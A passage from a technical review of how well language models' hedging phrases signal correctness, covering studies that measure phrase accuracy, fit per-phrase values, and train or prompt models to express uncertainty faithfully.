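- The averages are imprecise. Rounding to two decimal places alone means that the SciQ figure could be anywhere from 75% to 81%, before any sampling error.
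- Real answers include unhedged ones, and checking the "possibly" answers can't catch errors there.

The example also assumes that the user recognises every error when checking and that all errors matter equally. It may be better to check a drug dose marked "probably" before a film director's name marked "possibly", because a wrong dose could do more harm.

### Hedged against unhedged

The rule that needs the least evidence is to check hedged answers first. The hedging phrases don't have to signal different levels of confidence, but there must be evidence that hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones on the questions users ask and under the prompt the product uses.

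With the error rates in *Wrong with Confidence* (64% for hedged answers and 40% for unhedged ones), about 65 labelled answers of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But only about 17% of answers are hedged, so checking every hedged answer would catch about 25% of the errors, compared with 17% from checking the same number of answers at random.

Some models' wording barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Tao and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA. Under an ordinary prompt, GPT-5's wording had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, and an instruction to hedge when uncertain raised it only to 0.53. The same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.62 to 0.82. A developer should therefore try such an instruction before deciding that the wording isn't useful, and measure the result for each model separately.

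### Two or three bands

Merging phrases into bands makes sense when individual phrases are too rare or too similar to tell apart but groups of them still differ. Four phrases with 75 uses each make a band with 300 uses, which halves the standard error of the average.

Qwen3-32B's hedging phrases appear to form two bands, an upper one of "probably", "likely", "presumably" and "apparently" and a lower one of "might" and "possibly". If each phrase counts equally, the upper band has the higher average on all 11 of Liu and Cohan's datasets. The gap is 0.02 on SimpleQA, 0.09 on PopQA, 0.10 on SciQ and 0.32 on WNLI. The order is therefore dependable, but on SimpleQA the bands are too close to be much use.

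Merging the phrases into two bands also loses some information. On PopQA, the averages for "probably" and "possibly" differ by 0.16, almost twice the gap between the bands. The bands are closer together because "apparently" and "might" have nearly the same average but fall on opposite sides of the boundary. With enough data, a third band for "presumably" and "apparently" might be worth adding on PopQA, but not on SciQ, where "presumably" has the highest average of the six phrases.

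Choosing bands and measuring the gap between them on the same data exaggerates the gap. Suppose answers are right 70% of the time whichever of six phrases they contain, and someone measures accuracy over 50 uses of each phrase. Putting the three phrases with the highest measured accuracy in one band and the other three in another would produce an average gap of about 9 percentage points by chance alone. The two Qwen3-32B bands have this problem too, because the gaps between them are calculated from the same averages used to choose them.

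To avoid fitting the bands to the same answers used to test them, a researcher can set them beforehand by meaning, with "probably" and "likely" in one, "perhaps", "might" and "possibly" in another, and "I'm not sure" in a third. Another way is to choose the bands using half of the labelled answers and test them on the other half. Either way, the bands should keep the same order in every subject where someone will rely on them.

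### A fitted number for each phrase

A separate number for each phrase is worth having only if the phrases differ within a band and there are enough labelled answers to measure the differences. VOCAL, the method that Duan and colleagues developed, estimates these numbers from right and wrong answers in five steps:

1. Give the model a list of hedging phrases and ask it to work through each question, hedge its answer in natural language and list the phrases it used.
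2. Mark each answer right or wrong. The experiments used 300 questions from each dataset to fit the values and 1,000 others to test them.
3. Give each phrase a value between 0 and 1. An answer's score is the mean value of its phrases, so an answer with "I think" at 0.7 and "probably" at 0.9 scores 0.8.
4. Adjust the values to make the average penalty as small as possible. A right answer with score *s* has a penalty of −ln(*s*), and a wrong one has a penalty of −ln(1 − *s*). A score of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the answer is right and 1.61 if it is wrong.
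5. Add a further penalty when similar phrases have different values, so that common phrases can help to set the values of rare ones.

If each answer contains one phrase and there is no smoothing penalty, the best value for a phrase that appears in *n* answers, *k* of them correct, is *k*/*n*, which is its phrase accuracy. Beyond counting correct answers, VOCAL therefore adds smoothing and a way to handle several phrases in one answer.

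The smoothing penalty is

γ Σ *W*ᵢⱼ(*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)²,

where *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are the values of two phrases, *W*ᵢⱼ is their similarity and γ is 0.005. The similarity depends on how many three-item sequences the phrases share. If the items are letters, which would make the most sense for such short phrases, "likely" has a similarity of 0.67 with "unlikely" and 0 with "probably". Smoothing would then pull "likely" towards its opposite and do nothing to bring it closer to its synonym. A measure based on meaning would be a better choice, provided that it could tell "likely" from "unlikely".

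Smoothing this weak also does little for rare phrases. Suppose "very likely" appears alone in two of 300 answers, both wrong, and the only phrase similar to it is "likely", which has a value of 0.8. The two errors would still pull the fitted value of "very likely" almost to zero.

### How well the fitted numbers work

The table compares VOCAL's AUROCs with those of two measures based on token probabilities:

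| Dataset | Model | VOCAL | Better of two token-probability measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.573 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.645 | 0.627 |
| SciQ | GPT-4o | 0.700 | 0.663 |
| SciQ | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.717 | 0.568 |
| GSM-Hard | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.715 | 0.567 |
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.679 | 0.580 |

VOCAL does better in five of the six, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. It was trained on 300 labelled questions per dataset, while the token-probability measures used no labels. The hedged answers also came from a different prompt, so the methods were applied to different sets of answers.

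The most striking gain was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With human values for the phrases, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing. VOCAL raised it to about 0.6, but reversing the human values would have raised it to 0.59. GPT-4o tended to sound more confident when it was wrong on these problems, and learning this accounts for nearly all the improvement. This is good evidence that human values can mislead on some tasks, but it only weakly supports giving each phrase its own number.

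The values are also hard to fit when the model makes few errors. If a model gets 95% of maths problems right, 300 training questions contain only about 15 errors to divide among all its phrases. At that accuracy, the AUROC from 1,000 test questions would have a standard error of about 0.04. Duan and colleagues found that increasing the training set from 100 to 500 questions raised the AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60, so 300 may be too few in some cases.

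Values fitted to one model's answers also worked for other models on SciQ, so a developer could start with values from another model and replace them as labelled answers accumulate. But all the models answered questions from the same dataset, so this doesn't show that the values would work for a new subject.

The method also had a low calibration error, averaging 0.028 for GPT-4o over three datasets, after a further step that matched its scores to observed accuracy. But a method can be well calibrated without separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

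### The strange values for GPT-4o

Duan and colleagues report values for GPT-4o on SciQ that are implausible as probabilities, such as 0.677 for "almost certain", 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.000 for "likely". The fitting procedure could hardly produce 0.000, since a single right answer whose only phrase was "likely" would incur a very large penalty.

All 23 GPT-4o values are multiples of 1/31, and those for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same dataset are multiples of 1/25. This would happen if the original values were in steps of 0.01, spanned ranges of 0.31 and 0.25, and were then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Duan and colleagues rescaled scores this way for their calibration test, though they don't mention doing so for these tables. Rescaled ranks would also give equal steps, but they fit the ties less well. Two phrases share the value 20/31 and two share 21/31, whereas ranks that skip numbers after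 ties would put those pairs two steps apart.

If stretching explains the value of 0.000 for "likely", that value only means that "likely" had the lowest value in the table. Its original value depends on where the range began and ended. If the highest original value was 1.00, "likely" was originally 0.69, "very likely" 0.80 and "almost certain" 0.90. The human values are 0.66, 0.85 and 0.92, so the apparent difference from human meanings would nearly disappear for these phrases. The 1.00 is a guess, and confirming it would require the unscaled values.

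Stretching can't explain all the differences between phrases. "Pretty sure" has a value of 1.000 and "I'm pretty sure" 0.742, although they mean the same thing. In the table for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, "highly probable" has a value of 1.000 and "highly likely" 0.008. Of the 40 values in that table, 34 are above 0.99 or below 0.04. Such extreme values would be expected if many phrases appeared in only a few answers, since a phrase that appears in one answer has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%. The table also includes "important", "choice" and "given", which aren't hedges.

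Duan and colleagues don't report how often each phrase occurred, and anyone fitting such a table should. A simple safeguard for rare phrases is to pull their values towards the model's overall accuracy:

value = (*k* + *m* × overall accuracy) / (*n* + *m*).

Here *m* controls how strongly each phrase's value is pulled toward the overall accuracy. With *m* = 10 and an overall accuracy of 0.80, a phrase that was wrong both times it appeared gets a value of 0.67. A phrase that was right 50 times out of 100 gets 0.53, close to its measured accuracy of 0.50. The best *m* gives the most accurate predictions on answers held back from the fitting.

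### Why a table needs refitting in each domain

A table that works in one domain can fail badly in another. Suppose a developer fits values to SciQ answers and accepts any answer whose phrase has a value of at least 0.80. With Qwen3-32B's averages, and again assuming that confidence equals accuracy, both "probably" and "possibly" pass. If the model uses them equally often, 9% of the accepted SciQ answers are wrong. If the developer uses the same table on PopQA, 42% of the accepted answers are wrong. With a table fitted to PopQA, the developer would reject both phrases on SciQ, even though 91% of those answers are right.

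A phrase's accuracy can change between domains even if the model's hedging habits don't. Suppose a model uses "possibly" in 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. In a domain where it gets 90% of all answers right, its "possibly" answers are right 75% of the time. In a domain where it gets 50% right, they are right 25% of the time. In general,

odds that an answer with the phrase is right = overall odds × (phrase's share of right answers / phrase's share of wrong answers).

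The overall odds are 9 to 1 in the easy domain and 1 to 1 in the hard one, and the fraction in brackets is 1/3 in both. If that fraction stayed constant, a developer could update the whole table by measuring only overall accuracy in the new domain.

Qwen3-32B's averages suggest that this shortcut is unreliable. If the model's hedging habits were constant, the odds that a "probably" answer is correct, divided by the same odds for "possibly", would be equal on every dataset, because the overall odds cancel out. If we treat confidence as accuracy, this ratio is about 1.4 on SimpleQA, 1.9 on PopQA, 3.9 on SciQ and 7.9 on WNLI. The model's use of the phrases must therefore change along with its overall accuracy, and a developer has to measure that change with labelled answers from the new domain.

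Cross-dataset errors in the published studies were large enough that developers should expect to refit. Refitting two or three bands takes far fewer labelled answers than refitting dozens of phrases. For a band that is right two thirds of the time, a hundred labelled answers give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A product that receives questions from several domains also has to identify the domain of each question to choose a table. If it can't, the ranking of the bands is safer to use than their accuracy figures, as long as the ranking holds in every domain.

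### Phrases compared with other signals

Even a well-fitted table of phrases may be less useful than another signal. Tao and colleagues compared hedging phrases with several other signals on three sets of factual questions. The table below shows averages of their published results for GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) and Qwen3-235B. Token probabilities were available only for the last two.

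| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases, ordinary prompt | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Phrases, told to hedge when uncertain | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Stated percentage | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Token probabilities, two models | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Repeated sampling does best overall, with the lowest calibration error and nearly the highest AUROC. For the two open models, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than prompted phrases did on all three sets, and they require only one answer. Their high calibration error matters less when deciding which answers to check first, because that depends only on how the answers rank. Prompted phrases separate right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as stated percentages do, and they have a lower calibration error.

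These results may understate how well phrases can identify trustworthy answers, because the phrases were scored by their human meanings. Values fitted to each model might work better, as they did on GSM8K. The results may also overstate how well phrases work, because Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as an answer with zero confidence when they calculated AUROC. Suppose a model refuses 400 of 1,000 questions, gets 300 right and 300 wrong, and chooses its hedges at random. If refusals count as wrong, its AUROC is 0.79, even though its hedges are unrelated to which of the 600 actual answers are right. Anyone choosing among signals should also report the AUROC without refusals.

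The results behind these averages also vary widely between models. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.82 for prompted phrases and 0.49 for stated percentages, while the corresponding figures for GPT-5 were 0.53 and 0.72. A developer who chose a signal for one of these models based on the other's results would choose the worse signal. More reasoning may also help. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's wording became substantially more reliable when the model reasoned at moderate length before answering.

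For multiple-choice questions, letter probabilities are the natural choice if a developer has access to them. Terranova and colleagues found that these probabilities gave the best separation and calibration, with repeated sampling second overall.

When five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters answered freely, neither hedging phrases nor the average probability of the words in an answer was much better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.56 for phrases and 0.55 for word probabilities. Phrases also had the better Brier score, 0.41 against 0.49 (lower is better), but both scores were worse than the roughly 0.19 that would have come from giving every answer a confidence of 25%, since only about a quarter of the answers were right.

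This result is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.75 for token probabilities in the other study. Tao and colleagues used much larger models and short factual questions in English, while Terranova and colleagues used smaller models, seven languages and exam questions written as multiple choice. They also combined the token probabilities differently. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a new model and task.

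Repeated sampling can catch errors in confidently worded answers. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the phrase "fairly confident" when it gave the cause of a patient's stomach symptoms. The answer was wrong and wasn't even one of the options. Five sampled answers to the same question gave three different causes, which would have given the user a reason to doubt the first answer. Sampling can also correct needless doubt. When asked how to trigger a sneeze, the model gave the right answer with the phrase "not completely confident", but all its sampled answers agreed.

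The fairest way to choose a signal is to test every available one on the same labelled answers, excluding any used to fit the phrase values. It also helps to check whether the phrases add anything to a stronger signal, such as sampling consistency. If answers with the same consistency are equally accurate whether they contain "probably" or "possibly", a system that already uses sampling can ignore the wording.

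Using the phrases to choose which answers to sample again can still save money. In the example of 1,000 answers, taking 20 more samples for each would require 20,000 extra answers, while resampling only the "possibly" half would require 10,000. However, this would leave every error marked "probably" unchecked. On the earlier assumptions, that is 40% of the errors on PopQA but only 22% on SciQ.

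## Making phrases stand for distinct levels

Developers can try to make a model's phrases more distinct by changing its prompt, training it further, or having a separate program choose the phrases. Most studies of these methods report faithfulness scores, which a model can raise without making its phrases more distinct. In the most direct test of separation, a type of prompt that had raised faithfulness in earlier work made the phrases less distinct.

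### Telling the model that it knows its own uncertainty

The simplest method is to change the model's standing instruction. *MetaFaith* tested prompts that describe the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging phrases. It also tested prompts with the examples but without the description, to measure how much the examples contributed. The table shows faithfulness scores on PopQA, with ranges covering prompts written by two different models.

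| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples only | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone produced between about half and three quarters of the improvement. But none of these scores requires phrases to stand for distinct levels of confidence, since a model that always used one phrase, which readers took to mean 50%, would get 0.75.

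Liu and Cohan gave a prompt of this kind to four models and recalculated the phrase averages. "Error" here means the error within a dataset, as in their main results.

| Model | CV, original prompt | CV, self-awareness prompt | Error, original prompt | Error, self-awareness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
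| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The phrases probably overlap more than before, because their average scores moved closer together relative to their mean while the scores around each average apparently became more scattered. A rise in the models' overall confidence could also lower the CV without any loss of separation, but it probably isn't the explanation here. If confidence had only moved closer to 1, the scores behind each phrase would have bunched together too and the error would have fallen, but it rose in all four models.

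Both results can be true because a model can become more faithful just by sounding less certain overall. Suppose a model has equal numbers of answers with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. At first it adds "possibly" to half of the 0.2 answers and hedges no others. The average confidence is then 0.64 for unhedged answers and 0.20 for "possibly" answers. If readers take an unhedged answer to mean 1.00 and "possibly" to mean 0.38, the model's faithfulness score is 0.67. A new prompt then makes it hedge every answer, choosing at random between "probably" and "likely", which readers take to mean 0.68 and 0.66. Its faithfulness rises to 0.74, but answers with either phrase have an average confidence of 0.57, so the CV falls from 0.52 to 0.

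### Giving the model an explicit scale

A prompt could also specify which phrase the model should use at each level of confidence. For instance, it might reserve "almost certainly" for answers the model predicts it would repeat at least nine times in ten, "probably" for six to eight, and "possibly" for three to five.

The examples-only prompts in *MetaFaith* come closest to testing this idea, but they were scored for faithfulness. Liu and Cohan suggest giving a model examples based on its own phrase averages. These examples might make its use of the phrases more stable, but if "probably" and "possibly" average 0.66 and 0.50, they would also teach the model to keep the two phrases that close.

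A useful control for any such prompt would replace the phrases with neutral labels such as "level A" and "level B". If the model separated the labels well but not the phrases, the obstacle would probably be how it uses particular words. If it separated neither, it probably couldn't assess its confidence well enough to use any scale.

### Fine-tuning on a phrase scale

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, can replace the model's habits instead of arguing with them. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built their examples from the model's own answers:

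1. Ask the model a question and sample ten answers.
2. Split each answer into its separate claims. (In practice they skipped this step, because at least 98% of the answers made only one.)
3. Estimate the confidence of each answer as the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
4. Look up that confidence on a scale of nine phrases based on human interpretations. "Possible" covers 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" 0.55 to 0.70, and "certain" anything above 0.90.
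5. Insert the phrase into the answer, and train the model to produce the result.

They did this for 5,654 questions from PopQA. One version worked the phrase into the sentence, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*", and another added a short sentence such as "It is very likely" at the end.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Tuned, phrase within sentence | Tuned, phrase at end |
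|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The gains carried over to two other sets of factual questions. For OLMo 2 13B with the hedging phrase inside the sentence, faithfulness was 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.60 and 0.59 for the original model when asked to hedge.

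These scores don't measure how distinct the phrases' confidence levels are, but the published phrase frequencies allow a rough check. Randomly shuffling the tuned 13B model's phrases among its PopQA answers would give a faithfulness score of about 0.63, assuming readers take each phrase to mean the middle of its range. The actual score is well above that, at 0.78, so the model's choice of phrase follows its confidence. The gap doesn't show that neighbouring phrases such as "likely" and "quite likely" carry different levels of confidence.

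The phrases may not stand for distinct levels, because nine comparisons are too few for a scale this fine. If each new sample has a 50% chance of contradicting an answer, that answer should be called "possible", but it would get that label only 25% of the time. It would be called "likely" 41% of the time and "somewhat doubtful" 16% of the time. More samples or fewer phrases would give the model more consistently labeled examples to learn from.

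Putting the phrase at the end, after the answer, gave lower scores in all three models. This is evidence against the idea that models choose poor phrases because they write them before the answer, though the stiff wording may partly explain the lower scores. Eikema and colleagues suggest that phrases within a sentence are easier to learn because they read more naturally.

The financial cost was modest. Generating the examples for both versions took 15 hours, and training a model took about 2.5 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Accuracy fell slightly. OLMo 2 13B with the phrase inside the sentence scored 21.9% on PopQA and 41.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 23.6% and 44.7% with an ordinary prompt. Compared with the prompt that asked for hedges, the drop on Natural Questions was larger, at 6.6 percentage points.

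Many of the tuned model's answers also sound strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model said it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. On PopQA, it described 54% of its answers as impossible or almost impossible. This wording faithfully reflects how rarely the model's samples agree, but a person would say "I don't know" or "my best guess is".

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with less data and tested it against correctness. They estimated its uncertainty on 200 SimpleQA questions, using ten answers to each, and sorted the questions into five levels. Four other models together supplied 40 sentences per question expressing the matching level, for a total of 8,000 examples.

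| Qwen3-8B | AUROC, SimpleQA | AUROC, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary prompt | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Original, told to hedge when uncertain | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Tuned, ordinary prompt | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The tuned model did better on the dataset it hadn't trained on, without being told to hedge. But this AUROC includes refusals, which made up the lowest of the five levels, so the model may have learned when to decline rather than which phrase to choose.

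### Reinforcement learning with scoring rules

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. If the reward depends only on correctness, the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Several recent methods therefore add a scoring rule that rewards accurate confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a form of the Brier score:

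reward = *c* − (*p* − *c*)².

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the confidence the model states. If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, the average penalty is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a similar reward, and *RL-ARC* (2026) applies one to confidence stated during a model's reasoning as well as in its answer.

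These methods train models to state confidence as a number, but the same rule could train them to use phrases if each phrase had a fixed value. If "almost certainly" meant 0.92, "probably" 0.68 and "possibly" 0.38, the model would get the highest average reward by choosing the phrase closest to its chance of being right. It should switch from "possibly" to "probably" when that chance reaches 0.53, and to "almost certainly" at 0.80. But the incentive is weak near those boundaries. If the chance is 0.75, writing "almost certainly" instead of "probably" lowers the average reward by only 0.024, whereas a right answer adds 1. Training might therefore teach the model to distinguish the phrases at the ends of the scale long before it distinguishes neighbouring ones.

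The reward can also be based on how much a model's sampled answers vary. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) adjusts this measure of variation to match correctness and uses the result as a training target. Training on 18,000 questions took 10 to 14 hours on one H200 chip.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to Eikema and colleagues' method for phrases. Liu and colleagues first train a model to attach a confidence score to every sentence, mainly rewarding scores that match its sampling consistency. The model also predicts how well its scores match, and training gives extra weight to good answers for which this prediction was accurate. Another model then rewrites the answer, using phrases listed for each score. The table shows average faithfulness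 and accuracy over ten datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Self-awareness prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on a phrase scale | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the extra weight, numbers | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
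| Full method, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| Full method, phrases | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The last two rows show that turning the numbers into phrases loses little. The extra weight for self-prediction mattered most for Qwen3-8B, which ended up slightly less faithful than the original without it. The table also suggests that fine-tuning on a phrase scale can reduce accuracy far more on other tasks than Eikema and colleagues found on factual questions.

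Two details make the improvement harder to judge. Faithfulness is measured here with a revised version of the older score, but the original Llama model's ten scores all match those *MetaFaith* published using the older version. They may have been carried over, so it is safer to compare the trained methods with one another than with the original model. The ten datasets also weren't entirely new to the model. Reinforcement learning used only PopQA, but an earlier stage, meant to teach the output format, included 200 questions from each dataset with their confidence scores.

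### Steering an internal direction

Ji and colleagues found an internal direction for expressed uncertainty, so it may be possible to change a model's wording without retraining it. A developer could estimate the model's confidence in an answer, then add more of the direction when confidence is low and subtract it when confidence is high. Like a probe, this method requires access to the model's internals.

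Steering might not produce a scale of confidence, though. If the direction mainly separates answers from refusals, stronger steering would move the model from a plain statement to "I don't know" with few useful steps between. A simple test would be to steer the same answers at ten strengths and count the hedging phrases at each. If the most common phrase changed from "probably" to "possibly" before most answers became refusals, the direction could support at least two levels of hedging.

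### Choosing the phrase after the answer

A separate program can choose the hedging phrase instead of the model. It estimates the confidence of a finished answer and inserts the phrase assigned to that level. If "probably" covers estimates from 0.6 to 0.8 and "possibly" covers those from 0.3 to 0.6, the two phrases mark separate ranges of that estimate by design.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tested a more flexible version on five open models. Their best-performing estimate came from sampling 20 answers and finding the share that agreed with the most common one. They then adjusted this estimate using questions with known answers:

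adjusted confidence = σ(*w* × logit(original confidence) + *b*).

The logit turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds, σ turns the result back into a probability, and fitting chooses *w* and *b*. Finally, a program looked up the five phrases closest to the adjusted confidence, and a language model used them to rewrite the answer. The table shows how much this reduced calibration error when the adjustment was fitted on one dataset and applied to another.

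| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

The error fell in every case, so the adjustment transfers reasonably well. But as long as *w* is positive, the formula keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the original estimate did. If that estimate were uninformative, the best fit would have *w* near zero and every answer would get almost the same phrase, even though the calibration error could still fall a lot.

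The method also misses any error that the confidence estimate misses. If a model repeats the same error in all 20 samples, the program will insert one of its strongest phrases. Adjusting the estimate for correctness lowers the confidence of all fully consistent answers alike, so it can't distinguish the false ones.

Yeh and colleagues also tried giving the rewriting model the adjusted confidence without a list of phrases. The wording then followed the confidence much less closely, which supports giving models a list. However, the same three small language models judged the strength of both the listed phrases and the finished answers, so human readers might see a weaker relation between wording and confidence.

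### How to check that an intervention worked

The confidence estimate used to choose the phrases shouldn't also be used to test them. Suppose every answer has a true confidence of 0.70, and a program writes "probably" when at least 14 of 20 samples agree and "possibly" otherwise. On those same samples, "probably" averages 0.77 and "possibly" 0.60, although the answers don't differ in true confidence. With 20 fresh samples, both average 0.70. The AUROC and shuffling tests for separation described earlier should therefore use new samples.

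The separation between phrases also has to be measured against correctness, because a model trained on sampling consistency learns to express high confidence in wrong answers that it gives consistently. Yet aligning a model's stated confidence more closely with its accuracy can make it match the model's internal confidence less well. In *MetaFaith*, a prompting method designed to align confidence with accuracy cut Llama 3.1 8B's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.59 to 0.23.

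The test questions should come from subjects that no stage of training has used, including any stage that only teaches a format. Good results on another set of short factual questions are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how the model will perform on medical advice or long explanations. Tests should also report accuracy on these questions, since a model can become more faithful by giving worse answers and correctly marking them as doubtful.

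Some test prompts shouldn't mention uncertainty. A model that has learned to put a confidence phrase in every answer, as in Eikema and colleagues' training examples, may keep writing "it is certain that" before facts nobody would question. The model should add no such phrase to answers it is sure of, and still choose different phrases for the rest.

Testing a model on phrases that weren't in its training examples shows whether it learned a general skill or only memorized which phrase goes with which confidence level. Eikema and colleagues replaced their nine phrases with others, such as "good chance" and "highly probable", and got a similar faithfulness score of 0.80, but they first retrained the model on the new phrases. A harder test would be to ask the trained model, without retraining it, to answer casually or to use "I think", "perhaps" and "I doubt it". If the confidence levels for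 those phrases were also in a sensible order and clearly separated on fresh samples, the model would have learned to express its confidence in words it wasn't trained to use for that purpose.
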